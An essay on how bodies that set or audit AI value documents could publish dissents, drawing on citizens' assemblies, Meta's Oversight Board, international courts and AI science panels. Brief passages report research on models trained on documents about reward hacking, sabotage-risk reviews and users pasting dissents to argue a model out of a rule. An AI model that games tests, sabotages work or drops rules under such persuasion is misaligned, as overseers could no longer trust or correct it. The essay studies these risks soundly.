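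Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, found little independent guidance on writing AI value documents, although developers in several countries now publish them.

Revisions are better documented than drafting. OpenAI keeps old versions of the Spec online and summarizes changes in release notes. Its *Model Release Notes*, for instance, list an August 2026 update that clarified how models should relate to teenagers and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes describe the changes but do not record objections.

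Mowshowitz compared the October version with its predecessor line by line. The rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions had moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Instructions to "love humanity" and "be curious" no longer had their own sections. OpenAI said this part of the update retired style guidance, but Mowshowitz thought loving humanity was more than a matter of style.

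In this case the old text partly serves as a dissent, because it preserves the alternative that the company gave up. But it doesn't include the argument for keeping that alternative, and readers can't see proposals that never got into any version. Someone at OpenAI may have made Mowshowitz's objection before the update came out. If so, the public would learn more from that person's reasons than from comparing the two texts.

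### Minority reports in citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies bring together randomly selected members of the public to study an issue and make recommendations. They face much the same problem as OpenAI's consultation, and some publish their disagreements.

Assemblies use different voting thresholds. The newDemocracy Foundation, which designs assemblies in Australia, has often asked for 80% support before a recommendation enters the main report, with a minority report for views that fall short. Such a threshold can make a big difference on a small panel. If the imaginary panel from the first section voted six to two to keep the restriction on erotica, the 75% support would fall short. The panel would have to report that it could not agree, and the restriction would stay only because it was already there.

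Who writes the minority's text also varies. In Oregon, a panel of about two dozen voters studies a ballot measure and writes a statement for the official voters' pamphlet. In the first official reviews, in 2010, the members on each side wrote their own arguments, much as dissenting judges write their own opinions. When 21 of 24 panelists opposed a measure on longer prison sentences, the other three still had space to explain why they supported it.

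France's convention on the end of life, held in 2022 and 2023, presented both sides in a shared report. About 76% of the members who voted wanted to allow some form of assisted dying. The report also set out the arguments of those who did not, and 92% approved it. Evidently, many members who had lost on the main question were willing to approve a report that described their position fairly.

There is little evidence that minority reports change anything. Although the Oregon measure passed, the political scientist John Gastil and colleagues found in survey experiments that people who read the panel's statement were less likely to support longer sentences. But the statement also contained the majority's findings, so the experiments can't show what the three dissenters contributed.

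In 2016, a jury of more than 300 people in South Australia considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. Two-thirds rejected the idea under any circumstances, and the report recorded that one-third would accept it on certain conditions. The premier then proposed a referendum and did not drop the plan until the following year. The jury's division may have made it easier for the premier to continue with the plan, just as dissents have helped governments resist human rights courts. But the political effort the premier had put into the plan is enough to explain this.

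### Letting an AI write the compromise

Another way to handle a minority's disagreement is to rewrite the group's statement until the minority can accept more of it. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a language model they called the Habermas Machine, after a philosopher of public debate.

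Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. An AI system drafted several group statements and predicted how each member would rank them. Members ranked the best candidates, criticized the winner, and received a revised version. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Successful statements incorporated the dissenters' criticisms while keeping to the majority's position, according to an analysis of the wording.

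This has advantages over a separate dissent. The minority influences the text people will use, and nobody needs the time or skill to write an opinion. It also requires less courage from a member who fears the chair.

The weakness is that people can accept a statement because it leaves the hard question open. All eight members of the erotica panel might sign a statement that a model should treat adults as adults while protecting vulnerable users, but the staff who train the model would still not know whether to let it write the novelist's love scene. Perju made the same complaint about the EU court's single-text judgments.

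A value-setting body could use both methods, revising the text in response to criticism and then publishing dissents on whatever remains in dispute. The dissents would probably be fewer and more specific. The combination seems promising, but the British experiments did not test it, and their participants were looking for common ground on public questions rather than writing rules for a machine.

### Whether a dissent would confuse the model

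The main objection to publishing dissents from a value specification is that a model the company trains on the specification might learn from the dissents too. Courts don't have this problem, because judges can read a dissent and remember that it lost.

Anthropic's constitution is the clearest example of this worry. Anthropic wants all other training and instructions to be consistent with the constitution's letter and spirit, according to *Claude's new constitution*. During training, Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticize and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026). Claude also uses the constitution to create synthetic training data, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

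If the constitution contained both a ban on erotica and a dissent favoring an exception for novelists, Claude might refuse the novelist in some of the practice conversations it wrote from the document and help in others. Training on those conversations would then reward both responses. CoVal-full shows how this could happen, because its criteria often conflict so badly that no single answer could satisfy them all.

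A dissent might also supply arguments for exceptions. Anthropic explains its reasons to Claude because it wants the model to exercise judgment in new situations, but a model that responds to reasons might respond to the dissenters' too. Users could paste the dissent into a conversation and point out that some of the company's experts agreed with them.

The company could keep the dissent out of the operative text, the part the model has to follow, by publishing it as a separate document and leaving it out of the training data built from the specification. Accounting boards already separate the rule from the objections, and this seems to work for accountants.

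A dissent would fit more easily alongside OpenAI's Model Spec than inside Anthropic's constitution. The Model Spec already contains text that is not an instruction. It opens with the company's goals, which OpenAI says are not meant as direct instructions to the model, though they can help resolve ambiguities. Its examples include answers labeled as violations, which the model is not meant to copy. OpenAI also describes people as the Spec's primary audience, whereas Anthropic wrote its constitution mainly for Claude.

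Separation does not remove the risk entirely. AI companies train models on large amounts of internet text, which may include a published dissent. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that discussed reward hacking, or gaming a test instead of doing the task, without demonstrating it. Documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking made the model do it more. Further training of the usual kind removed the most severe behavior but not every effect.

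The effect may not carry over to dissents, because those documents made claims about what Claude does, while a dissent argues about what Claude should do. The internet is also full of criticism of these specifications. A few pages by panel members would add little to it, although they might influence a model more because of who wrote them.

A company could instead show the dissent to the model deliberately and make its status clear. The October 2026 Model Spec already asks for something similar from GPT, which, in Mowshowitz's summary, should point out its disagreements with decisions while continuing to support human oversight and correction. Anthropic has also said it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the constitution. Both companies are trying to train models that can recognize an argument against a rule and still follow it. If they succeed, a dissent should do little damage.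 If reading a dissent would make a model abandon a rule, a clever user could probably persuade the model to abandon it without one.

Most of this exchange is inference. The companies have described in general terms how they use the documents, but no published study appears to have tested how a dissent affects training. Outsiders are uncertain about the effect of even the main text. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* points out that much of the constitution is deliberately hedged, so a great deal depends on a training process that Anthropic has not described in detail.

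A company could test this objection without much difficulty by training three copies of a small model on the same rule: one with no dissent, one with the dissent in a separate, clearly labeled document, and one with the dissent mixed into the rule itself. Researchers would then compare how often each copy broke the rule, both in cases the dissenters disputed and in cases where the whole panel agreed. If the objection is right, the third copy should break the rule more often than the first. The second copy's result would show whether labeling the dissent and keeping it separate is enough to prevent the problem.

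## Disagreement in bodies that review AI companies and models

A body that reviews a company's past actions has less reason to worry about confusing a model, because the company does not write training data from the body's verdicts. The fullest record of disagreement inside such a body comes from Meta's Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. The Board mostly judges posts on Facebook and Instagram, not AI models, but much like an AI audit body, it decides whether a company followed its published rules and the human rights standards it promised to respect.

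Few technology companies have anything similar. TikTok and Spotify have safety councils, but *Platform Oversight in Practice* (Chala, 2026) says such councils only give advice. They do not rule on individual cases or publish reasoned decisions. Twitter dissolved its council in 2022.

### How a disagreement gets into a decision

Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can ask the Oversight Board to review their case. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions that year, so the Board has a very wide choice of cases. Under the Board's bylaws (2025), staff assign each standard case to five members, largely at random, and at least one must come from the region the post mainly affects. All five must vote. They draft a decision, any other member can comment on it, and a majority of the whole Board can send the case to a new panel.

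Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), panels should aim for consensus and can decide by majority if they don't reach it. The charter says the decision may include "the reasons for divergence". The bylaws require that, if the panel cannot agree, its decision "will also include any concurring or dissenting viewpoints". The charter prevails if the two documents conflict, but they probably don't, since the bylaws only require something that the charter permits.

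The Board does not reveal who sat on a panel, and members promise to comment on decisions only through joint statements that cover all views. A member who disagrees can therefore have their reasons included in the decision but cannot sign them or publish a longer version elsewhere. The minority also doesn't fully control the wording, because a majority of the whole Board must approve the text.

Other rules largely address Azizi's worry about reappointment. Board members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees who appoint them can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content, and a member's pay cannot depend on the outcome of cases. Members who want another term get it automatically if they have done the work their contracts require.

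The Board as a whole is less secure than its members. Anonymity protects a member from being singled out, but it can't protect anyone if Meta stops funding the Board. Meta appoints the trustees and provides the money. In 2024 it added $30 million, enough to fund the Board through 2027, and the bylaws let Meta consider the Board's performance when deciding on later funding.

### Two videos about transgender people

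The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (April 2025) contains one of the Board's most thoroughly argued disagreements. In the first video, a woman confronts a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom at an American university. In the second, a transgender girl wins a state championship race. The caption names the girl, who was under 18, and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Users reported both posts, Meta left them up, and a majority of the Board agreed with Meta.

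Meta loosened its hate speech policy in January 2025, after the users posted the videos. The whole Board accepted that neither post broke the new version. Members disagreed about whether the posts broke the old version or Meta's separate policy on bullying, and about what human rights standards required.

| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Did the captions deny that transgender people exist, which the old policy banned? | No, they disputed the gender of two people | Yes, they treated being transgender as a delusion |
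| Did the posts call for exclusion, which the old policy also banned? | No, nobody demanded that either person leave | Yes, exclusion was their overall purpose |
| Was the athlete a "voluntary public figure", whom Meta protects less from bullying? | Yes, because she chose to run in a state championship | No, because she had not sought the media attention |
| Did the posts create an imminent risk of discrimination or violence? | No | Yes |

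On the last question, both sides applied the same six-part test for incitement, taken from a United Nations plan. They also agreed on many facts, including that the account behind the posts was influential and known for hostility to transgender people. The majority thought this mattered little because the account's owner had no formal authority, so followers would not take an opinion as an instruction. The minority pointed to the account's large following, the hundreds of hateful comments under the posts, and research linking the owner to earlier cases of harassment and threats.

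Much of this disagreement is about how long Meta should wait before removing a post. The majority would restrict speech on a subject of public debate only when harm was likely or imminent, and warned that removing offensive posts drives their authors to platforms where everyone agrees with them. The minority replied that by the time violence was imminent, Meta would be too late to prevent it. More data on hate crimes would help with the factual dispute, but it would not settle how much risk justifies removing a post.

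The published reasons in the athlete's case show that the majority accepted Meta's result but not its argument. Meta had called her a voluntary public figure because she had given an interview to a school newspaper a year before the race. The whole Board rejected that reason as too weak. The majority argued instead that an older teenager who enters a high-profile race can expect publicity and that the rules should respect her choice. The minority answered that the press was interested in the girl's gender identity, which she couldn't control, and that the rule left such a child to choose between giving up the sport and being harassed, which it called "circular cruelty".

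That phrase is some evidence that a single text approved by a committee doesn't have to be bland. Unlike the EU court's joint judgments, the Board's decision gives both sides of the disputed points.

The decision also contains a concurrence, in which some members of the majority thought that Meta was free to ban misgendering as long as it published a clear rule and enforced it consistently, but that human rights standards did not require it to. If Meta later wanted a stricter policy, it could rely on this passage without contradicting the Board's result. If the decision had given only the result, readers might have concluded that the majority thought such a ban would be wrong.

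### How Meta responded

Because the Board upheld Meta's decision, the company did not have to do anything about the posts. Meta had told the Board that it would have kept them up as newsworthy even if they had broken its rules. The Board also made four recommendations, which do not bind Meta but which it must answer publicly within 60 days. The Board asked Meta to study how the January changes might harm LGBTQ people and to stop using the word "transgenderism" in its policy. It also asked Meta to let people name someone who could report bullying on their behalf, and to make sure that a victim's report was not overlooked among reports from strangers.

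The decision records no dissent from any of these recommendations. Even so, Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), updated in June 2025, lists all four as "assessing feasibility". Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'* described this as declining to commit to any substantive change. The following March, Meta was still assessing whether to drop the word, according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning*. The division over the posts does not explain this delay well, since no member had objected to the recommendations. Meta had also chosen the wording itself only a few months before the Board criticized it.

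Meta did not have to respond to the minority's reasons. The minority thought Meta was far too quick to treat children as public figures. Its proposal to change this was practical and would have affected many children who are not transgender, but none of the four recommendations included it, so Meta never had to say whether it agreed. In the American gas pipeline case, by contrast, a federal court required the majority of a commission to respond to its dissenter.

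Outside the company, the campaign group GLAAD made use of the minority's reasons. It had urged the Board to find against the posts, and when it criticized the ruling, it pointed out that a minority had agreed with its reading of the bullying policy. This is only one group's reaction, but the dissent seems to have given GLAAD a better argument for continuing the dispute rather than making the loss easier to accept.

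### How often the Board divides

In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, Douek (2024) counted a minority view in 14 of the Board's 39 cases (36%) through July 2023. Three of the four full decisions that the Board released together in April 2025 were divided, according to the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. Members disagreed about the gender identity videos, posts showing South Africa's apartheid-era flag, and anti-migrant posts from Poland and Germany. They agreed unanimously that Meta should have removed three posts encouraging violence during the 2024 riots in Britain. These four decisions are too few, and their subjects too contentious, to show that the Board has become more divided.

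The Board's 36% share of cases with a published minority view is higher than the Norwegian Supreme Court's and much lower than the US Supreme Court's. But the US court has nine justices, while the Board's panels have five members, and larger panels are more likely to disagree. The formula that Epstein and colleagues used for courts adjusts for panel size. If each panelist independently has a 70% chance of favoring one side, five panelists will disagree in about 83% of cases. Dividing 36% by 83% gives a willingness to dissent of about 0.43, compared with 0.65 on the Supreme Court and 0.12 on the federal appeals courts.

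The estimate is rough because it assumes that the Board's cases are about as hard as the courts' and that panelists decide independently. Members of the full Board who were not on the panel may also have added to some of the minorities. Still, the Board picks its cases from hundreds of thousands and tends to choose difficult ones, so it would be surprising if its members agreed on nearly two-thirds of them from the start. The charter's instruction to seek consensus probably accounts for some of the agreement. Douek similarly complains that minority views are rare given the complexity of the issues and the size of the Board.

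### Whether Meta follows divided decisions less often

Governments took longer to carry out divided rulings of the European Court of Human Rights than unanimous ones. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether Meta also takes longer to carry out the Board's divided decisions. Chala's study of 147 Board decisions from 2020 to 2025 recorded the region, language, subject, procedure and outcome of each case, but does not list disagreement among members as a variable.

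The Board reports that Meta had carried out, was working on, or said it already followed 74% of the Board's 317 recommendations up to 2025. That figure is generous, because published information showed that Meta had fully implemented only 60 and partly implemented 47, together about a third of the 317. Meta described the rest of the 74% as under way or finished but did not publish enough to prove it.

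Meta and the Board can also disagree about whether a recommendation has been carried out. The Board asked Meta to give researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older tool for tracking posts, access to its replacement within three weeks. The Board said it would consider this done when Meta supplied a list showing that at least 75% of them had got access in time. In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said it would not share such lists, described the recommendation as partly implemented, and marked it complete.

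Comparing the recommendations from divided decisions with the rest might produce a result that is hard to interpret. If 36% of the 317 recommendations came from divided decisions and Meta had demonstrably acted on about a third of all 317, the share acted on would have to differ between the two groups by about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. The real threshold would be higher, because several recommendations often come from one decision and tend to have the same outcome.

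A more serious problem is that members who disagree about a post often agree about what Meta should change, as they apparently did in the gender identity case. A useful study would therefore have to record dissents from each recommendation separately and note whether each dissenter wanted Meta to do more or less.

Meta has less room to use a dissent against the Board's rulings on individual posts, because those rulings are binding unless carrying them out would break the law. When the majority ordered Meta to remove the two anti-migrant posts, the company could not keep them up by citing the minority. It has more freedom with similar posts. Under the charter, Meta is to consider whether it is technically and operationally feasible to apply a ruling to identical content in a parallel context. If Meta disliked a ruling, it could use the minority's reasons to argue that the next post was different,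 much as judges use dissents to read a precedent narrowly. Meta is not known to have done this.

### A minority view that later looked stronger

In a series of cases about the click-through warning screens that Meta puts over disturbing images, a later panel moved toward the view of an earlier minority. In June 2022 the Board approved a warning screen on a graphic video of a wounded person in Sudan. That November it rejected one on a photograph from Ukraine of what appeared to be a dead body lying face down in a street. The majority thought the screen was unnecessary because the photograph showed no clear signs of violence. A minority would have let Meta "err on the side of prudence".

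In June 2023 the Board approved a warning screen on a video of Armenian prisoners of war and casualties. It reasoned that letting users choose whether to look was proportionate and respected the prisoners and their families. This is closer to the minority's position in the Ukraine case than to the majority's.

It is weak evidence that the minority persuaded anyone. Douek does not credit the minority with the change, and the 2023 decision relied on the Sudan case, which the Board had decided before the minority wrote. The Board also suggested that the Ukrainian photograph was less graphic, so the two results may be consistent. Chance could also explain the difference, because each case goes to a different panel of five, and two panels can easily have opposite majorities without any member changing their mind.

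Under the charter, earlier decisions are supposed to be "highly persuasive" in similar cases, which gives later panels a reason to engage with past reasoning. Douek found that they seldom did so in depth. The minority in the Ukraine case didn't mention the Sudan decision, its best precedent. A dissenting judge who leaves out a helpful precedent can expect a lawyer to find it for the next case, but few people read the Board's decisions that closely, and no lower courts have to interpret them.

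### What unsigned minority views leave out

Douek's main criticism of the Board's minority views is that they usually lacked detail, and often consisted of a sentence or two noting that some members disagreed. The criticism was fair when Douek counted them, but the minority views in the April 2025 decisions are much better. In the gender identity case, readers can follow the minority's argument on every disputed rule.

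Douek also criticized the Board for not revealing how large a minority was, and it still does not. The Board had 21 members in April 2025, and its decisions refer to "a minority of the Board", which could mean anywhere from one panelist to ten. An 11–10 split would suggest a much less stable rule than a 20–1 split. A moderator or user who wants to know whether the Board might soon change its mind about misgendering has no vote count to go by, unlike people who follow the Bank of England.

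Withholding names also hides a dissenter's usual leanings, which full appeals courts seem to consider when they decide what to rehear. Readers of the Board's decisions can't tell whether a dissent comes from a member who objects to nearly every post that stays up or from one who almost never does, and they can't check whether a member is consistent from case to case. Douek adds that when opinions are unsigned, poor reasoning doesn't hurt any member's reputation, and a change in panelists makes the whole Board look inconsistent.

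American lawyers may find the practice stranger than Europeans do. A law blogger at Reason complained about an unsigned decision that referred to an unnamed minority, and observed that even academic articles usually have an author's name on them. Diritti Comparati's *The Facebook Oversight Board* describes disclosing a dissent while keeping the whole panel anonymous as a unique solution. It also points out that outsiders can't verify whether anonymous panels are as diverse as the Board intends.

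The case for anonymity is stronger for the Board than for most courts. The bylaws say it is for the members' safety, and the Board decides cases about wars, riots and authoritarian governments. A member who lives under one of those governments might not dare to sign a dissent, or even a majority opinion. Hiding who sat on the panel protects a dissenter better than anonymity would on an ordinary court of five, because any member of the Board could have written the dissent.

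But safety is no reason to hide the number of dissenters, because the Board could publish a vote count without naming anyone. That might put some pressure on members if the split were 20–1 and one member's views were well known, but it would be fairly harmless in most cases. The legal scholars Laurence Helfer and Molly Land, whom Douek cites, would go further and let members write separate opinions, which would help readers see where the Board's standards are still changing.

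### Panels that summarize science

Scientific panels on AI mostly report what researchers know, but they can also report where researchers disagree. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, explained that experts differ widely on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Some find this implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to prepare for.

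That passage describes uncertainty in the field, and every contributor could agree it is accurate. A contributor would dissent if they thought the passage was wrong, perhaps because it gave a fringe opinion the same weight as a common one. Readers need to know about both. If a report lists only the range of opinion, they may assume that its contributors agreed on how to describe that range. And if a contributor publishes a minority view about the science as a dissent, readers may wrongly think that the report ignored that view.

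The United Nations General Assembly created a similar body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel's annual report is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, so members do not have to agree on what governments should do. They still have to choose which risks to include in the summary that most officials will read, and a member could reasonably object to that choice while accepting every finding in the full report.

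The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act has a more active role because it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest models, if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must include the facts and the reasons for concern. It is much like a whistleblowing dissent, except that it comes from a whole panel rather than one judge.

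Disagreement matters most when the panel decides not to send an alert. If several members saw a danger and the rest did not, the minority's reasons would be useful to the AI Office even if the majority turned out to be right. The AI Office could read those reasons in confidence, without publication. A warning about a model's dangerous abilities may contain details that nobody should publish until the company has fixed the problem.

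### Company committees and outside reviewers

The bodies closest to AI companies' decisions publish much less. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees whose main power is to elect members of the company's board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors who can delay a model's release until the company addresses their safety concerns. When the companies described these bodies in 2023 and 2024, neither promised to publish members' votes or dissenters' reasons.

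If OpenAI's committee split three to one over a new model and the majority approved it, the public would see an ordinary release. The dissenter could warn the rest of the board, which may be enough if the other directors listen. Anthropic's trustees are one step further from such decisions. The trust can replace directors over time, but outsiders learn about as little from an unexplained change of director as from an unexplained resignation.

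Outside reviewers have been more open about disagreement. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work, along with a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Like a judge writing a concurring opinion, METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of Anthropic's argument.

Such disagreement is useful even when it doesn't change the result. Anthropic will have to assess more capable models, and an argument that was good enough for a weak model may fail for a stronger one. Readers who know which steps of the argument METR doubted can check whether Anthropic fixed them in its next assessment.

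METR also differs from a dissenting member in ways that affect how much it can say. It has no vote on whether Anthropic releases a model, so its disagreement cannot stop a release or win a concession in return for silence. But it signs its reviews and has its own reputation, which outsiders can judge across several companies. Its weak point is access, because a reviewer that depends on a company for confidential information has some reason to be gentle.

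## Rules for publishing dissents in an AI body

An outside reviewer such as METR can decide for itself what to publish. Members of a body that a company sets up need rules for publishing dissents, and they should agree on them before their first serious disagreement, when nobody yet knows whom a given rule would help.

To compare the choices, suppose a nine-member body approves changes to a company's value specification. Users often ask the company's model to collect everything public about a named private person. The request is usually lawful. Many of these users are checking a landlord or a date, but a few are stalking someone. The members vote six to three to let the model refuse if the user has not given a reason. The three dissenters would let it refuse only if something in the conversation suggests harassment.

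### Who may dissent, and from what

The simplest rule lets only voting members dissent. A group preparing a report for ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet domain names, accepted minority statements only from appointed members, limited each member to one, and printed them as an appendix. The limit stops one persistent member from filling the appendix. Several members could still submit overlapping dissents, so the nine-member body might also let members sign a joint statement, which is easier to answer than separate dissents that repeat one another.

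Members may also disagree with a decision to do nothing. The EU's scientific panel on AI has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of members must agree before the panel can send the AI Office an alert about a model. If only 30 members wanted to send an alert, the panel could not send it. Those 30 could not publish a dissent if the rules allowed dissents only from alerts that the panel sends.

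A company can also avoid a dissent by not consulting the body at all. In 2022 the Taser maker Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board first, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned. A dissent rule could let members publish a statement that the company had bypassed them, so they could object publicly without resigning.

If the right to dissent is broad, members can use it to reargue every minor procedural vote. A reasonable rule would allow dissents only from final decisions, refusals to act and failures to consult.

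### Signed or unsigned

Whether members sign their dissents is the hardest choice, because the answer depends on who can end their appointments. The legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack call the problem the *judicial trilemma*. They argue that an international court can fully have only two of these three things:

- *independence*, the freedom to decide a case on the facts and the law
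- *accountability*, which here means that a judge needs reappointment to stay on the court
- *transparency*, which here means that outsiders can tell how each judge voted

As in Azizi's defense of secrecy, a vote can hurt a judge only if the judge wants another term and the people who grant it can see the vote. A rough formula for what a dissent may cost its author is

*V* × *q* × *r*

where *V* is the value to the member of another term, *q* is the chance that whoever makes the appointment learns how the member voted, and *r* is how much an unwelcome vote then reduces the chance of reappointment. Suppose another term on the nine-member body is worth $180,000 in fees, everyone can see the votes, and an unwelcome vote cuts the chance of reappointment from 90% to 60%. A signed dissent then costs its author an expected $54,000. If members serve a single term, *V* is zero and the cost disappears.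 If votes are secret and the company has only a 20% chance of working out who dissented, the cost falls to $10,800.

The four courts that Dunoff and Pollack studied handle the problem differently. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, and the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) hears appeals in trade disputes.

| Court | Term | Can outsiders see each vote? | What the court gives up |
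|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the European Union | 6 years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | 9 years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | 9 years, renewable | Yes | Some independence |
| WTO Appellate Body | 4 years, renewable once | No, dissents are unsigned | Transparency |

### Evidence from international courts

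The best test comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which removed accountability but kept its votes public. In 2010 it replaced renewable terms with single nine-year terms. *Shaping the Bench* (Hermansen and Naurin, 2023) cites research finding that judges then became significantly less likely to defer to their home governments. New appointments alone probably don't explain this, since the change applied immediately to sitting judges too.

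Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, compared the arguments in separate opinions from before and after the reform. Judges on single terms wrote more separate opinions. They more often criticized the state that had appointed them or advised it on how to carry out a judgment, and less often defended it. This is encouraging evidence that members with secure positions will sign honest dissents.

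When terms are short and renewable, members can lose reappointment over past decisions, as happened at the WTO. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a Korean member of the Appellate Body. It publicly linked the decision to four cases that Chang had heard as one of three members, and held him responsible for the results. Appellate Body reports name the three members who heard the appeal and keep only individual views, such as dissents, anonymous.

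The account comes from *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (Hillman, 2017). Hillman was an American member of the same body. When Hillman's first term ended in 2011, the trade press reported that the US trade office thought Hillman had not been aggressive enough in writing dissents. Hillman had sat on only one case that directly challenged American trade remedies, and the United States won it. So a member can apparently lose a seat for dissenting too little, and a secret vote does not protect a member whom a government blames for the whole panel's decision.

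### Objections to the trilemma

Hillman agrees that independence matters most but thinks a court that regularly publishes unsigned dissents should count as transparent, because the arguments can stand on their own. They can, but outsiders may also want to know whether a member always takes the same side, and unsigned dissents don't show that. In *The Road Not Taken*, Dunoff and Pollack (2022) compared three international courts and found that dissents had little systematic effect on the courts' legitimacy, but patterns of dissent that suggested bias did matter.

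Hillman also argues that accountability is less dangerous when many states share it, since no single state can then threaten a judge. But at the WTO, sharing the power let any member block a reappointment. A company that appoints its own panel holds that power alone and has a direct interest in the outcome.

A newer objection is that secret votes protect judges less than Azizi and others have assumed. In *Shaping the Bench*, Hermansen and Naurin (2026) studied reappointments to the EU's Court of Justice. A 2023 draft covers all 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when a government could have reappointed a judge. Judges were significantly less likely to be reappointed if the new government was politically further from the one that first appointed them. Governments couldn't see the judges' votes, but they could look at a judge's background and who had chosen them.

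The case for secrecy is weaker when a government replaces judges for their known political views. But those judges cannot keep their jobs by changing their secret votes, so the votes may still be honest. Secrecy can therefore protect a decision even when it does not protect the judge. Over several rounds of appointments, though, the government gets a court closer to its own views.

Some of the other evidence for the trilemma is weak. Dunoff and Pollack relied partly on interviews with judges, and few judges would admit to changing a decision to keep their job. Courts also hide votes for reasons unrelated to reappointment; John Marshall had life tenure and still wanted the Supreme Court to issue a single opinion.

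### When the company appoints and pays the members

*V* and *r* are likely to be large for a company's panel, because one company decides on renewal, pays the fees and is affected by the panel's decisions. It may also employ the people who take the minutes. In that case, an unsigned dissent hides the author's name from readers but not from the company, so it doesn't protect the member. Anonymity protects members only if an independent secretariat runs the vote and company staff leave the room.

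Even then, the dissenters' anonymity may not last. Nine people can form 84 groups of three, so an outsider learns little from a 6–3 vote about who dissented. But if colleagues are sure who two of the dissenters are, only seven candidates remain for the third, and the wording of the dissent may identify that person.

Letting each member choose whether to sign would probably work badly. Dissenters who wanted the company to have more freedom could sign safely, while those who wanted stricter rules would have more reason to stay anonymous, so most signed dissents would favor more freedom for the company. Another option is to publish the names after all the members have left. That would help historians and people checking for bias, but users would wait years for the names. A body could also give each member a permanent label, such as "Member C", so that readers could follow a voting record without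 a name, though people who knew the members would probably work out who was who eventually.

*Independence and Impartiality in the Judicial Trilemma*, a reply to Dunoff and Pollack, points out that nobody can tell how transparency affects independence without knowing the rules on accountability. For an AI body, this means choosing the terms of appointment before deciding whether members sign their dissents. Members who serve one long term should sign them. If the company insists on renewable terms, it should publish the vote count and the dissenters' reasons without names.

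The case for signing dissents is stronger in a body that sets values than in one that audits them. A dissent about privacy may rest on the author's experience as a social worker or a journalist, and readers can weigh it better if they know that. In an audit body, readers can check a claim that the company skipped a safety test without knowing who made it. The company also has more reason to punish that claim than an opinion about privacy. When auditors' positions are insecure, anonymity therefore gives them more protection and withholds less useful information from readers.

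### Protection from removal

A single term of six or seven years would remove the fear of non-renewal, but the company could still put pressure on a member by dismissing them early, cutting their fee, or calling fewer meetings if it paid by the meeting. The body's charter would need to fix the fee in advance and allow removal only for misconduct, as determined by someone other than the company.

A member who can't be reappointed will also want another job, and AI companies are large employers. Barring members from working for the company for two years after their term would help, though it would make the seats harder to fill.

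The EU panel deals with conflicts of interest by barring its experts from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one while they serve, and by making their declarations of interest public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. But the Commission appoints the experts, and their two-year terms are renewable. The trilemma implies that signed dissents would expose them to more pressure from the Commission than from the companies.

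If members are strongly protected from removal, the company may instead weaken the whole body by leaving vacancies open or stopping its funding. The WTO's seven-member Appellate Body lost one member in June 2017 and another in August, with a third due to leave in December, and governments could not agree on how to replace them. A charter can reduce this risk by letting the remaining members fill any seat the company leaves empty for 90 days, and by requiring several years' funding in advance.

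### Timing, length and evidence

A dissent is most useful if it comes out with the decision, while people are still paying attention. The fuller versions of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons came out after the war had begun. But requiring a dissent and decision to come out together lets a slow dissenter delay an urgent decision.

ICANN's group published its report at once with the minority statements it already had, gave members 48 hours to revise, withdraw or add statements, and then circulated an updated appendix. The chance to withdraw matters because a majority may change its text in response to a draft dissent. Two days is probably too short for the nine-member body, whose members have other jobs. It could require draft dissents ten days before publication. In an emergency, it could publish the decision and the vote first and the dissent within two weeks.

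A limit of perhaps 1,000 words, with supporting data in an appendix, would make dissents easier to read and answer. The body should also provide someone to help dissenters with drafting.

The rules on evidence should differ for dissents about facts and dissents about values. A dissenter who makes a prediction should say what would prove it wrong. A dissenter who objects on principle can't do that, but can describe a request that the majority's rule would handle badly. If the company has withheld the relevant data, the dissenter should still be able to dissent and say that the data was withheld.

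In the invented case, the three members publish this dissent:

> Adults should not have to explain a lawful request to a machine before it will help them. We also expect the rule to fail in practice, and predict that fewer than half of the people the model turns away will come back with a reason. If more than half do, we were wrong about how the rule would work, but we would still hold our first objection.

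### A duty to reply

Meta never had to answer the minority's proposal about children in the gender identity case, because the Oversight Board had not made it a formal recommendation. A duty to reply to dissents would prevent this. The majority is best placed to answer arguments about values, but the company should answer claims about its own product, since it has the data.

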